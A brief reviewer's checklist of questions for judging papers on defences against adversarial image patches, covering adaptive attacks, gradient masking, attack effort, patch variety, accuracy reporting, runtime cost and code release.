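- **Adaptive attack:** Did the attacker target the detector and the model together, and does the paper report how often one image defeated both?
- **Gradients:** How did the attack get through thresholds, masks and random steps, and did the researchers try an attack without gradients?
- **Effort:** Did success level off as the attacker used more steps, starting points and positions?
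- **Variety:** Did the attacks include smooth, low-contrast and naturalistic patches optimised against this detector?
- **Repair:** Does the paper report clean accuracy and robust accuracy as well as how well the defence located the patch?
- **Cost:** How long does the complete defence take per image, and on what hardware?
- **Code:** Did the researchers release the code and the trained model, so that someone else can attack them?
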